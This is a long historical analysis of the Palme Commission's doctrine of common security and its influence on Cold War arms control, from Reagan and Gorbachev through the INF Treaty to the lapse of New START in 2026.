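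Bahr told Spencer that this idea contradicted the experience of history, in which a country became secure by beating its enemy. It conflicted less with the thinking of the American arms controllers, since Schelling had already likened two protected nuclear forces to an exchange of hostages. *Common Security* (2007), an entry in a lexicon of Asia-Pacific security terms, notes that the report also traced the risk of an "inadvertent" war to the security dilemma. But Schelling had concluded that enemies could agree on some things while still threatening each other, whereas the commission wanted them to stop relying on the threat.

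Bahr said that the two blocs already lived in a state of common security "de facto", whether they liked it or not. Palme turned this into advice that governments should show restraint and stop seeking an advantage through arms. This advice also assumes that a government which recognizes that its security depends on its rival will answer restraint with restraint. It will in a stag hunt, where each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government could accept all four steps of the argument and still prefer to arm while its rival held back.

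### The six principles and the programme

The commission set out six principles:

1. All nations have a legitimate right to security.
2. Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations.
3. Nations must show restraint in their policies.
4. No nation can attain security through military superiority.
5. Common security requires reductions in armaments and limits on their quality.
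6. Governments should avoid linking arms negotiations to political events.

Palme proposed parity, or rough equality in military strength, instead of superiority. He argued that a government that accepts parity has to negotiate, because only the two sides together can define it. He also rejected linkage, arguing that arms talks need continuity and cannot serve as "rewards for an adversary's good behavior". Vance had argued much the same about linkage inside the Carter administration during the Ogaden war.

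The commission divided its programme into steps for the next two years and for the next five. Its members thought a broad breakthrough was possible by the end of 1983 if the superpower leaders wanted one. They called for a ban on all nuclear tests, a worldwide ban on chemical weapons and universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Peace Bureau, in *Common Security* (2022), also lists cuts in strategic weapons, a treaty to remove medium-range missiles from Europe, and a ban on weapons in space. Palme said no government would have to abandon its basic convictions to carry out any of these measures.

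The commission's most disputed proposal was a zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons in Central Europe, reaching 150 kilometres on each side of the border between the blocs. Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, had proposed a broader plan in 1957. He wanted to clear nuclear weapons from Poland and both German states, and later from Czechoslovakia, according to *The EU and NWFZ/WMDFZ*, a chapter of an online course on non-proliferation. The commission wanted to move only the short-range weapons that armies kept near the front.

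Battlefield nuclear weapons were dangerous because they had to be kept near the front. A nuclear artillery shell could travel about 30 kilometres at most, so its gun stood in the path of any invasion. If enemy tanks broke through, the commander would soon have to fire his nuclear shells or lose them. His government might have to decide within hours whether to use them, before it knew whether it faced a border clash or a general war. Keeping the shells out of a zone stretching 150 kilometres back from the border would give it more time. Each side could demand a limited number of inspections inside the zone if it suspected the other of cheating.

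NATO had brought nuclear weapons to Europe to make up for what it saw as its weakness in conventional (non-nuclear) forces. The commission therefore made the zone conditional on the two alliances first agreeing to rough parity in conventional forces. Palme complained that people who discussed the zone kept missing this condition. The alliances had been negotiating troop numbers in Vienna since 1973, and he urged the foreign ministers to settle the remaining problems by the end of 1982. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

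Palme also wanted to reduce the chance that small wars would draw in the superpowers. When he spoke, there was fighting in Lebanon, Afghanistan, El Salvador and Chad, and between Iran and Iraq. Britain and Argentina had just fought over the Falkland Islands. He proposed that the permanent members of the Security Council, who could each veto its decisions, agree in advance how to handle border conflicts in the Third World. The United Nations would send a fact-finding mission, then observers, and then troops, if possible before the shooting started. It would not rule on who owned the disputed land.

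He expected each superpower to stay out of distant regions more readily if it could count on the other to do the same. Such an understanding might have helped détente survive the wars in Angola and the Ogaden. But the plan needed the consent of the governments arming the two sides in such wars, and the commission had no way to obtain it.

### How common security differs from related doctrines

In collective security, states promise not to attack one another and to join forces against any state that breaks the promise. Newcombe (1990), in *What is Common Security?*, compared this to criminal law, because the members agree on the punishment before they know who the offender will be. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorized force and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. No coalition could have driven the Soviet army out of Afghanistan without risking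 a nuclear war. Common security was meant for two enemies who know each other well and whom nobody else can punish. The commission's programme included elements of both common and collective security, since Palme called his procedure for border conflicts a first step towards collective security.

Around 1992, American analysts began to write about cooperative security, in which states that no longer expect to fight work together to make a large attack hard for anyone to prepare. From 1991 the United States paid to dismantle missiles in the former Soviet Union and guard the warheads, with help from officers who had once aimed them at American cities. Brezhnev would never have let American contractors into Soviet missile bases. Common security requires less trust, because the two governments can remain opponents.

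The Commission on Global Governance, a later international panel, summarized Palme's doctrine in its chapter *Promoting Security*. In that summary, security lasts only when everyone shares it, and cooperation has to follow principles of equity and justice. This is more demanding than Bahr's argument, which required only that both sides wanted to survive.

Deterrence and common security both start from mutual vulnerability, but they lead to different behaviour in a crisis. In October 1973, Kissinger and his colleagues answered Brezhnev's letter by putting American forces on alert to deter Moscow from sending troops to Egypt. A government following Palme's advice would have started with the urgent consultations that both sides had promised four months earlier, though it might still have had forces ready in case they failed.

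Opponents sometimes confused common security with unilateral disarmament, in which a country gives up weapons whatever its rival does. The British Labour Party's conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1980, and Owen left the party the following year, partly because he opposed it. Palme wrote in his introduction to the commission's report, quoted by Dahlgren, that the commission did not propose unilateral action by any country and wanted balanced limits reached through negotiation. Newcombe allowed one kind of unilateral action, a limited step meant to invite a similar one from the rival. Kennedy's pause in atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963 was such a step.

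### Whether common security depends on deterrence

In September 1983 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a conference to examine the new doctrine critically. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) collects the papers. Bahr restated his principle, Schelling wrote about limiting war, the economic historian Emma Rothschild about deterrence, and the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann about common security itself. Alois Mertes, a Christian Democrat in the West German foreign ministry, wrote about defensive security, and Vadim Zagladin, a senior official of the Soviet Communist Party, wrote about the Soviet idea of security.

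The commission wrote in its report that common security "must replace the present expedient of deterrence through armaments". Yet Bahr had begun from mutual assured destruction. Without this mutual vulnerability, a nuclear war might have a winner, and the enemy would no longer be a partner by necessity. Bahr seems to have accepted this. He told Spencer that he later advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev not to worry about American superiority, because nothing could happen while mutual assured destruction lasted. Bahr therefore saw common security as a sensible way to live with deterrence, while Palme hoped to do without deterrence. The text the commissioners had agreed on allowed both readings.

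One argument for Palme's position is that two countries can be vulnerable to each other and still be safe without exchanging threats. Britain has no defence against French nuclear missiles and makes no effort to deter France from launching them. But Britain and France are safe from each other because, unlike the superpowers, they have no quarrel worth a war. The commission proposed to begin common security while the superpowers' quarrels continued, so it could not assume the kind of relationship that makes deterrence unnecessary.

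Palme's other argument was that deterrence would eventually fail. He told the General Assembly that it "cannot be made foolproof" and that stability built on weapons could not last indefinitely. A small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of failure in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 50 years, that is about 40 per cent for a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and about 5 per cent for a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent.

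Nobody knew the true figure, and a defender of deterrence could add that giving it up was also risky. Palme said that a conventional war in Europe would "almost inevitably escalate to a nuclear war". If deterrence failed once in a thousand years on average, but a conventional war had a 2 per cent chance of starting each year without it, dropping deterrence would make nuclear war up to 20 times as likely. The commission proposed balancing and reducing the armies first, to make a conventional attack less tempting. This is reasonable, but it leaves deterrence in place until the armies are balanced.

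Palme's claim that limited nuclear war was "simply an illusion" was also open to dispute. He argued that believing in it required incredible assumptions that leaders would stay rational under intense pressure, command systems would keep working, and armies would keep their discipline amid devastation. But Schelling and Halperin had wanted arms control to limit a war as well as prevent it, and if every nuclear war must become total, there is little point in preparing to stop one once it has started.

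A government can doubt that it could control a nuclear war and still keep the hotline ready in case it can. Palme rejected plans that depended on control. NATO had such plans because its threat to use nuclear weapons if it was losing in Germany was more credible if it could start with only a few. If Palme was right, carrying out that threat would have been close to suicidal, and NATO governments did not want to tell Moscow so.

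The premise that no country can protect itself alone is true of protecting cities, as McNamara's calculations had shown, but less true of security in general. The United States became safer when it put missiles on submarines, and it didn't need Soviet permission to do so. The move may have made the Soviet Union safer too, since Washington had less reason to launch in haste. SIPRI states the doctrine more carefully than Palme did, saying that a country can't obtain security "in the long run" simply by its own decisions about deployment. This wording allows for useful steps by one side, and Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, gave the conference a paper on unilateral actions as confidence-building measures.

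### Rivals with unequal intentions

The commission met while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan. In December 1981 the communist government of Poland imposed martial law and arrested thousands of members of the independent trade union Solidarity. Many people in the West thought the main danger was a government that did such things, not a misunderstanding between two frightened states. Newcombe, a supporter of common security, wrote that the idea contained no "good guys" and "bad guys". An opponent could have called this a flaw, because an ambitious rival, like Germany in the 1930s, may accept reassurance and ask for more.

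Bahr designed his argument to withstand this objection, at least in part. It assumes only that Soviet leaders would rather live than die, not that the Soviet Union is peaceful or just. Even an ambitious government can misread a radar screen, and its victims have an interest in preventing such mistakes. A right to security also does not include a right to rule other nations. The commission's second principle condemned the invasion of Afghanistan without naming it, and Palme included that war among those he deplored.

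But an ambitious government may share the fear of nuclear war and still exploit it. If neither superpower dares to start a nuclear war, the bolder one can make small gains and trust the other not to risk war over them. Nixon had worried about this in 1969 when he called arms talks a possible "safety valve". The commission gave up linkage, the usual remedy, and instead offered restraint and United Nations troops, which both depended on the cooperation of the government that needed restraining. On nuclear weapons, the doctrine is convincing even against an aggressive rival, because accidents, false alarms and a race for first-strike weapons endanger both sides. It gave governments much less help in getting the Soviet army out of Afghanistan.

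The two societies also differed in openness. Palme praised the peace movements, churches and doctors who had pressed governments to negotiate. These groups could press Western governments because they were free to march and publish. Soviet citizens had no such freedom, and the authorities harassed the small independent peace group that Moscow activists founded in June 1982. Critics concluded that public pressure for restraint would fall mainly on the West. Supporters could answer that negotiated limits bind both sides equally, whoever pressed for them, and that the commission had asked for inspections. But Sakharov's 1973 warning about trusting a closed society applied here too.

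### Whether anyone can define parity

The superpowers had learned over ten years that simple counting could not settle parity, because each side could choose a measure that showed it to be behind. In SALT I, Nixon had accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviets because the Americans were ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

Conventional forces were even harder to compare. In the Vienna talks, NATO counted over 150,000 more Warsaw Pact soldiers in Central Europe than the Pact admitted to having, so the two sides could not even agree on the starting numbers. Bahr told Spencer that Soviet officers knew they led in numbers but not in quality or firepower. If one alliance has twice as many tanks and the other has better ones, even an impartial judge could not say what ratio would make them equal. Geography made the comparison harder, because Soviet reinforcements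 could reach Germany by rail while American ones had to cross the Atlantic.

Palme agreed that nobody could work out parity from the outside. He thought it was whatever the two sides accepted in negotiation. That makes the principle workable, but governments cannot use it to judge whether an offer is fair. Still, a government that has accepted parity can't openly insist on being ahead, as Nixon and Kissinger had found when they tried to get four American missile defence sites for one Soviet site.

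A stranger difficulty is that Bahr's premises don't require parity. As Jervis had argued, a country that can still ruin its rival after absorbing a first strike does not need to match the rival's arsenal. Parity mattered politically, because American senators would not approve a treaty that seemed to leave their country behind, and Soviet leaders wanted the world to treat them as equals. The commissioners, mostly politicians, probably understood this better than the strategists did.

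### How governments received the report

Washington paid little attention to the commission's report. Barry Blechman, a former adviser to the commission, recalled in *Common Security 2022 (2022), by the Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau (IPB) and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC)* that American arms control groups received the commission's report well, but the media and the political establishment did not. He said the political atmosphere was "the opposite of the Palme Commission". The Reagan administration was building up American forces and thought the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously only when it faced a stronger opponent. But the administration did not reject arms control altogether, and it opened new talks on strategic weapons within a week of Palme's speech.

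The British government welcomed the report in general terms. In the House of Lords on 17 November 1982, Lord Belstead, a foreign office minister, said that Britain wanted to work for a comprehensive test ban and was helping to study how to verify one. Lord Kennet then asked whether he agreed that the nuclear-free zone was among the most interesting proposals, and Belstead said he did not, according to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament.

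His government later gave its reasons in Hansard's *Nuclear weapons germany* (1989). Weapons stationed outside the zone could still hit targets inside it. Many of the weapons were small and mobile, so inspectors could hardly verify that they had gone. Either side could also rush them back in a crisis, which would make war more likely.

Palme had answered most of this in 1982. He said that if the zone had little military value, governments took little risk by agreeing to it. He admitted that armies could bring the weapons back, though not as easily as sacks of potatoes, and he described the zone as a confidence-building measure that would reduce the pressure to fire early. The British point about a crisis is the strongest of the three, because trucks carrying nuclear shells towards the border would look like preparation for an attack. But they would also give the other side some warning, which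 shells already at the front do not. Which effect matters more depends on whether leaders use the extra hours to talk or to move their own weapons, and nobody had evidence about that.

Palme became prime minister again in October 1982, and his government asked the members of both alliances for their views on a nuclear-free zone 300 kilometres wide. In January 1983 Moscow replied that it liked the idea but wanted a zone 500 or 600 kilometres wide, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Nuclear-free zone outlined for Europe by Soviets*. That would have covered nearly all of both German states. The Soviet army could have moved its weapons back into Poland or the Soviet Union, while NATO had much less land behind West Germany. Moscow had accepted Palme's principle in a form that suited its own interests, which gave NATO governments another reason to distrust the proposal.

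In Sweden, Palme had asked Bahr how best to turn the ideas into policy. Dahlgren writes that the conservative opposition accused Palme of letting a foreigner influence Swedish foreign policy. The United Nations showed more interest. A group of governmental experts met four times in 1984 and 1985 to study security policies based on cooperation, and described them in *Concepts of Security*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). By then Arbatov had been explaining the commission's discussions to Gorbachev, who would soon matter far more to the commission's influence than any of its official readers.

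Forty years after the original report, and just after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation issued six new principles. They begin with the security of people rather than nations, and they call for international rules on artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space. They no longer mention parity, superiority or linkage. The organizations also wrote that nuclear deterrence had "categorically failed to achieve peace and stability", whereas the Palme Commission had more carefully claimed that it could not be relied on for ever.

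## 1983 to 1991: common security reaches the leaders

In June 1983 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor as Soviet leader, told the retired American diplomat Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation even if nobody wanted it. He called this danger the two countries' "common foe". Relations then got worse. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In November the first of NATO's new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks about them.

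### The war scare of 1983

From 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a war. It involved headquarters rather than armies in the field. In 1983 the staff used new message formats and simulated moving up through each stage of alert, whereas in earlier years they had started at the highest stage. According to a well-known account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. The account relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, and on RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

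In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles checked this account against the archives of Moscow's allies and found little to support it. RYaN was still a research project on the use of computers in intelligence, and its staff did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. East German intelligence knew the plot of the exercise beforehand. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes, which is hard to explain if their commanders feared a real one. Six weeks earlier, a Soviet satellite system had reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it as a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once.

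Some Soviet units did prepare for nuclear war, however. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, wrote in a 1989 memorandum published by the National Security Archive that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded, after more than 75 interviews, that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The board wrote before historians could use the Eastern archives. But Miles relies partly on the absence of evidence in the records, and many Soviet military and KGB files remain closed.

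The two sets of evidence fit together fairly well. Soviet leaders probably did not expect an attack, but some of their air units in Central Europe prepared for one. The danger was that American commanders would raise their own alert level in response, and that each side's precautions might then confirm the other's fears, much as Schelling had described in 1960. The commanders noticed the Soviet alert but, with Perroots advising caution, did not respond with one of their own.

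### Reagan's two frames

Reagan was describing the Soviet Union as an adversary and nuclear war as a shared danger well before Able Archer. In April 1982 he told radio listeners that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1982). On 8 March 1983 he warned a convention of evangelical Christians against ignoring "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". In the same speech he called for cuts in the world's nuclear arsenals and, one day, their elimination.

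Two weeks later, in his *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), about 80 per cent of the speech was about rearming against the Soviet Union. Reagan showed aerial photographs of Soviet equipment in Cuba and Nicaragua, and said the Soviet Union had 1,300 warheads on intermediate-range missiles while the United States had none. He then lamented relying on retaliation and asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" Kosygin had made much the same moral case for missile defence at Glassboro in 1967, but by 1983 Moscow was defending the ABM Treaty, which restricted such systems.

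Soviet analysts saw SDI, together with accurate new American missiles, as part of a plan for a first strike. Reagan acknowledged in his speech that a shield combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive. He seems to have thought Soviet leaders would believe him when he denied any aggressive intent.

Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended it, "without being in any way soft on them". The next day a small group of officials discussed a speech to clarify American policy, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff began drafting it that month. The Able Archer scare may have hurried the speech along, but it can't have caused Reagan's horror of nuclear war, which he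 had been voicing for at least a year and a half.

In his *Address to the Nation and Other Countries on United States-Soviet Relations* on 16 January, Reagan (1984) accused the Soviet Union of exploiting regional wars, breaking arms agreements and denying people their rights. He also said that the two countries' most important common interest was to avoid war and reduce arms, and that their dislike of each other's systems was "no reason to refuse to talk". He linked the rivalry to the case for talks by arguing that Soviet leaders would compromise only if they got something in return, and that rearmament had given the United States something to offer.

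In November 1985 Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva. Their joint statement, reprinted by the Reagan Library (1985), repeated Reagan's line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised not to seek military superiority, which was close to the Palme Commission's fourth principle. They agreed to aim for 50 per cent cuts in nuclear arms but could not agree about SDI. At home, Gorbachev stressed the words about nuclear war, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had kept SDI, according to the National Security Archive (2005). The two leaders had agreed on the statement without trusting each other. Gorbachev still regarded Reagan as the leader of a "hostile imperialist world", in the words of his adviser Anatoli Cherniaev.

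### Common security in Moscow

Egon Bahr believed that Gorbachev had learned common security from the Palme Commission. During one of its meetings, Arbatov told Bahr to watch a promising young man named Gorbachev, who was responsible for agriculture. Bahr decided to forget the name because he thought nobody in charge of Soviet agriculture had a future. When they met in the spring of 1985, a few weeks after Gorbachev took power, Gorbachev surprised him by explaining common security as if he had thought of it himself. Bahr told Spencer that he later asked Arbatov how this had happened, and Arbatov said he had described the commission's discussions to Gorbachev every time he came home from a meeting.

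Gorbachev made the idea public at the Communist Party congress that opened on 25 February 1986. He told the delegates that security between the Soviet Union and the United States "can only be mutual", and that it was vital that all feel equally secure. An assassin killed Palme in Stockholm three days later, while the congress was still sitting. Much of Gorbachev's report still followed the old doctrine that capitalism and socialism were locked in conflict. Cherniaev, in *Gorbachev’s Foreign Policy*, thinks the mixture helped Gorbachev, because the congress had approved a text that he could later cite in support of his reforms.

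Later that year Gorbachev went further and said that interests common to all people came before the interests of any class. This broke with earlier Soviet defences of coexistence, including the Central Committee's letter of 1963, which had treated peace as a way to win the class struggle without a world war. Gorbachev argued that a policy aimed at one side's victory would keep tension high and might lead to war. Holloway, in *Moving to Globalization*, considers putting common interests above class the most important change in Soviet thinking, because it abandoned Lenin's view that the struggle between capital and labour drove world politics. Yegor Ligachev, a senior conservative in the Politburo, objected publicly in August 1988 that international relations still had a class character.

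The new thinking also affected how Soviet leaders explained their failures. In May 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the war in Afghanistan had brought a larger American presence to the region, angered the Muslim world and turned Pakistan openly hostile. He was describing a security dilemma, in which the Soviet Union had made itself less safe by trying to secure its southern border. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan on 15 February 1989.

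### Reykjavik

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Western governments and several of his own colleagues took this for propaganda. Before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik in October, he told his aides to prepare offers the Americans could accept. Any proposal that weakened American security was "bound to fail", he said, because Washington would never agree to it. In the same talk he gave a more practical reason for wanting a deal, saying that the Soviet Union was about to enter "an arms race we cannot afford" and would lose it.

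At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Reagan welcomed this, and by the second day they were talking about abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev's one condition was that, for ten years, both countries stay in the ABM Treaty and keep research on space-based defences inside the laboratory. Reagan insisted on the right to test outside it, and the summit ended without an agreement.

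Deep cuts would have made a missile shield more important. A shield that could stop 500 warheads would let 2,500 through if the other side retaliated with 3,000, so deterrence would hold. If cuts reduced the retaliatory force to 500, none would get through. Gorbachev was therefore being asked to shrink his arsenal while the United States worked on a defence that might defeat what was left. Reagan thought of the shield as insurance against cheating in a world without missiles, and compared it to the gas masks that armies kept after poison gas was banned. He offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev didn't believe he would, because the United States would not even sell him dairy equipment.

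Their disagreement depended on whether missile defense or disarmament would come first, and neither man could guarantee the order. A defense deployed after the last missile was gone would threaten nobody, but one deployed while the two sides were still cutting their missiles could make a first strike possible.

Gorbachev had already begun to doubt that SDI was worth fearing so much. Soviet scientists told him that countermeasures would cost about a tenth as much, and in the spring of 1986 he wondered aloud whether to "stop being afraid of SDI". After Gorbachev released Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, Sakharov publicly urged him to stop making arms cuts depend on SDI. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, with no condition about SDI.

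### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched nuclear and conventional missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty abolished a whole class of weapons, whereas earlier agreements had set ceilings. The two countries had destroyed their missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991.

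| Missiles destroyed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | 677 | 889 |
| Range of 500 to 1,000 km | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and each of its 654 SS-20s carried three warheads. But the SS-20s could not reach the United States, while the American Pershing II could hit the western Soviet Union within minutes of launch. One Soviet general called the new American missiles a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". The treaty removed those missiles in exchange for Soviet weapons that threatened America's allies. Each side could keep the nuclear warheads after taking them off the missiles.

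Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors since the 1950s. They first gave way in September 1986 at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 states agreed to give 42 days' notice of large military exercises and allow inspections on demand. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors began by visiting missile bases and checking the numbers each side had declared. They watched the other side burn, crush, cut up or blow up its missiles, and returned to make sure the bases had closed. After that, each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 for another five. Once inspectors named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

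A factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so a closed canister leaving the factory could have held either. The United States therefore stationed up to 30 inspectors permanently near the factory, where they measured outgoing vehicles, X-rayed canisters and had a few opened each year. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at a former Pershing plant in Magna, Utah.

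A complete ban made verification easier, because finding a single missile would prove cheating, whereas under a ceiling of 500 it would show very little. Gerard Smith had made the same argument for banning missile defences altogether. American openness also had limits. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. When Moscow showed that it might accept, American officials realized that Soviet inspectors could demand to enter intelligence sites and private defence plants, and they withdrew the proposal.

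### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet government was meanwhile breaking the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, because one deep inside it could also help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

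American critics feared that the Krasnoyarsk radar was the first part of a nationwide missile defence. Soviet officials probably chose the site to save money. The military needed to watch for missiles from submarines in the North Pacific, and one radar at Krasnoyarsk was cheaper than building in the permafrost farther north. Building it there was still illegal, and it gave opponents of arms control their best evidence that Moscow cheated.

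Gorbachev let three members of Congress inspect the unfinished radar in September 1987, and stopped work on it soon afterwards. In September 1989 his government agreed to demolish it without asking for anything in return. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze then told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about it.

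American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could operate, but the Soviet Union corrected the violation only after its leaders decided that honesty mattered more than keeping the radar. The United States complained for six years but stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### Ideas, economic decline or American pressure

Scholars disagree about why Soviet leaders made so many concessions. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas Do Not Float Freely*, argued that Western arms controllers, peace researchers and social democrats passed common security to Soviet experts, who passed it to Gorbachev. The Soviet system was hard for outsiders to influence, but once its leader accepted an idea, he could quickly make it policy. Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, traced similar contacts among scientists and doctors over nuclear testing and missile defence. Brooks and Wohlforth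 (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, replied that the Soviet economy had been falling behind since the 1970s while the cost of competing kept rising, so most Soviet leaders would have had to retreat. Admirers of Reagan give more credit to his rearmament and SDI.

These explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When Moscow should concede | What it should concede |
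|---|---|---|
| Transnational ideas | Once people who hold the ideas can reach the leader | What the rival fears most, even if this saves little money |
| Economic decline | As the decline becomes plain, whoever is leader | The most expensive forces and commitments |
| American pressure | While the pressure is greatest | What Washington has demanded |

American pressure explains the content of the INF Treaty better than its timing. The treaty was close to the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in 1981, when Moscow rejected it and many in the West thought he had designed it to fail. But Soviet leaders walked out of the talks while the pressure was rising, between 1981 and 1984. They made their largest concessions between 1987 and 1989, after American military budgets had stopped growing, and Gorbachev dropped his condition about SDI once he was less afraid of it. Bahr thought the new American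 missiles had delayed agreement by two or three years because they gave the Soviet military more influence, though he admitted that this was "pure speculation".

Economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted a cheaper rivalry. His remark before Reykjavik about a race he could not afford is strong evidence, because he made it in private to people who had to act on it. Brooks and Wohlforth also point out that officials who did not like the new thinking, among them Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, accepted the need for cuts. But Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, knew the economy was in trouble and changed little. This doesn't refute the argument, since both men were old and ill and governments often react late, but it does mean that economic decline does not explain why the change came in 1985 rather than 1980 or 1990.

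Soviet decline also doesn't explain some of what Gorbachev gave up. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, a halt that lasted 18 months while the United States went on testing, and he later let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. These steps saved hardly any money, and the missiles he destroyed under the INF Treaty were already paid for. A leader who only wanted to save money could have stopped building new missiles, kept the inspectors out and waited for a better offer. Gorbachev's choices make more sense if he was trying to reassure the other side, as one would expect from Evangelista's account.

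The cuts that Gorbachev announced at the United Nations on 7 December 1988 fit both theories. He promised to reduce Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw armoured divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, without asking NATO for anything in return. Soldiers and tanks were expensive, and they were also what Western Europeans feared most. He told the aides drafting the speech that the Soviet Union had more troops in Central Europe than NATO did and could not expect Western public support while it kept them there.

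Leaders can also adopt ideas because they need them. Van Oudenaren and Conte, in *Understanding Soviet Foreign Policy*, a study from Gorbachev's time in office, describe how earlier Soviet leaders rewrote doctrine from above whenever it no longer fit events. Stalin adopted "socialism in one country" in 1924 after revolutions had failed elsewhere, and his successors dropped the inevitability of war in the 1950s. On this view, Gorbachev needed a reason to retreat and found one in the West. Holloway agrees that the new thinking responded to Soviet problems, but argues that other responses were possible in 1985. He cites the informed guess of Georgi Shakhnazarov, another of Gorbachev's advisers, that an old-guard leader might have reformed the economy on Chinese lines and continued the arms race. The best reading of the evidence is that decline made Soviet leaders look for a way out, and that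 common security helped Gorbachev choose one that also made his rivals feel safer.

### Bahr as a witness

It is harder to show that Gorbachev got the idea from Palme's commission. Arbatov sat on the commission and knew its arguments, but Bahr offers only Arbatov's word, repeated years later, for what he told Gorbachev, and both men had reason to like the story. Cherniaev contradicts it, writing that academics supplied ideas such as the indivisibility of security "only later", when Gorbachev had already changed course. But Cherniaev had his own reason to give Gorbachev the credit, and he became Gorbachev's adviser only in 1986, so he was in no position to know what Arbatov had said in private before then.

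The wording of the 1986 congress report is close enough to the commission's to make some borrowing likely. But Gorbachev could have picked up the idea elsewhere, since by then, as Holloway notes, many people around the world believed that security in the nuclear age had to be mutual. Bahr's account of his own advice is easier to check against events. He says he urged Gorbachev to give up the Soviet lead in conventional forces because Western Europeans feared it, and in December 1988 Gorbachev began to do so. Bahr also recalled telling Kissinger at a conference that Moscow might offer a real balance in those forces. Kissinger called this "unthinkable", then said that such an offer would put them on the eve of a new era. Bahr could not remember the date of the conversation, and he described it in 1994, after he had been proved right.

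## 1991 to 2026: the treaties lapse, and scholars dispute why they had worked

In July 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START, the first treaty to make deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. Five months later the Soviet Union broke up, and Russia took over its treaties and most of its arsenal. For about a decade the United States and Russia got on fairly well. By February 2026 the war in Ukraine had set them against each other again, and the main treaty limits on their missiles, warheads and missile defences were no longer in force.

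### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002. He wanted defences against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and he did not expect Russia to answer with an arms race. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. But in 2018 he unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as Russia's reply to American defences.

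The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when President Donald Trump withdrew the United States. Inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later tested a ground-launched cruise missile that American officials said broke the range limit. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014, and Russia denied it. Trump's officials also pointed out that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

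New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. In 2021 President Joe Biden and Putin extended it for five years without conditions. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating over other weapons. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

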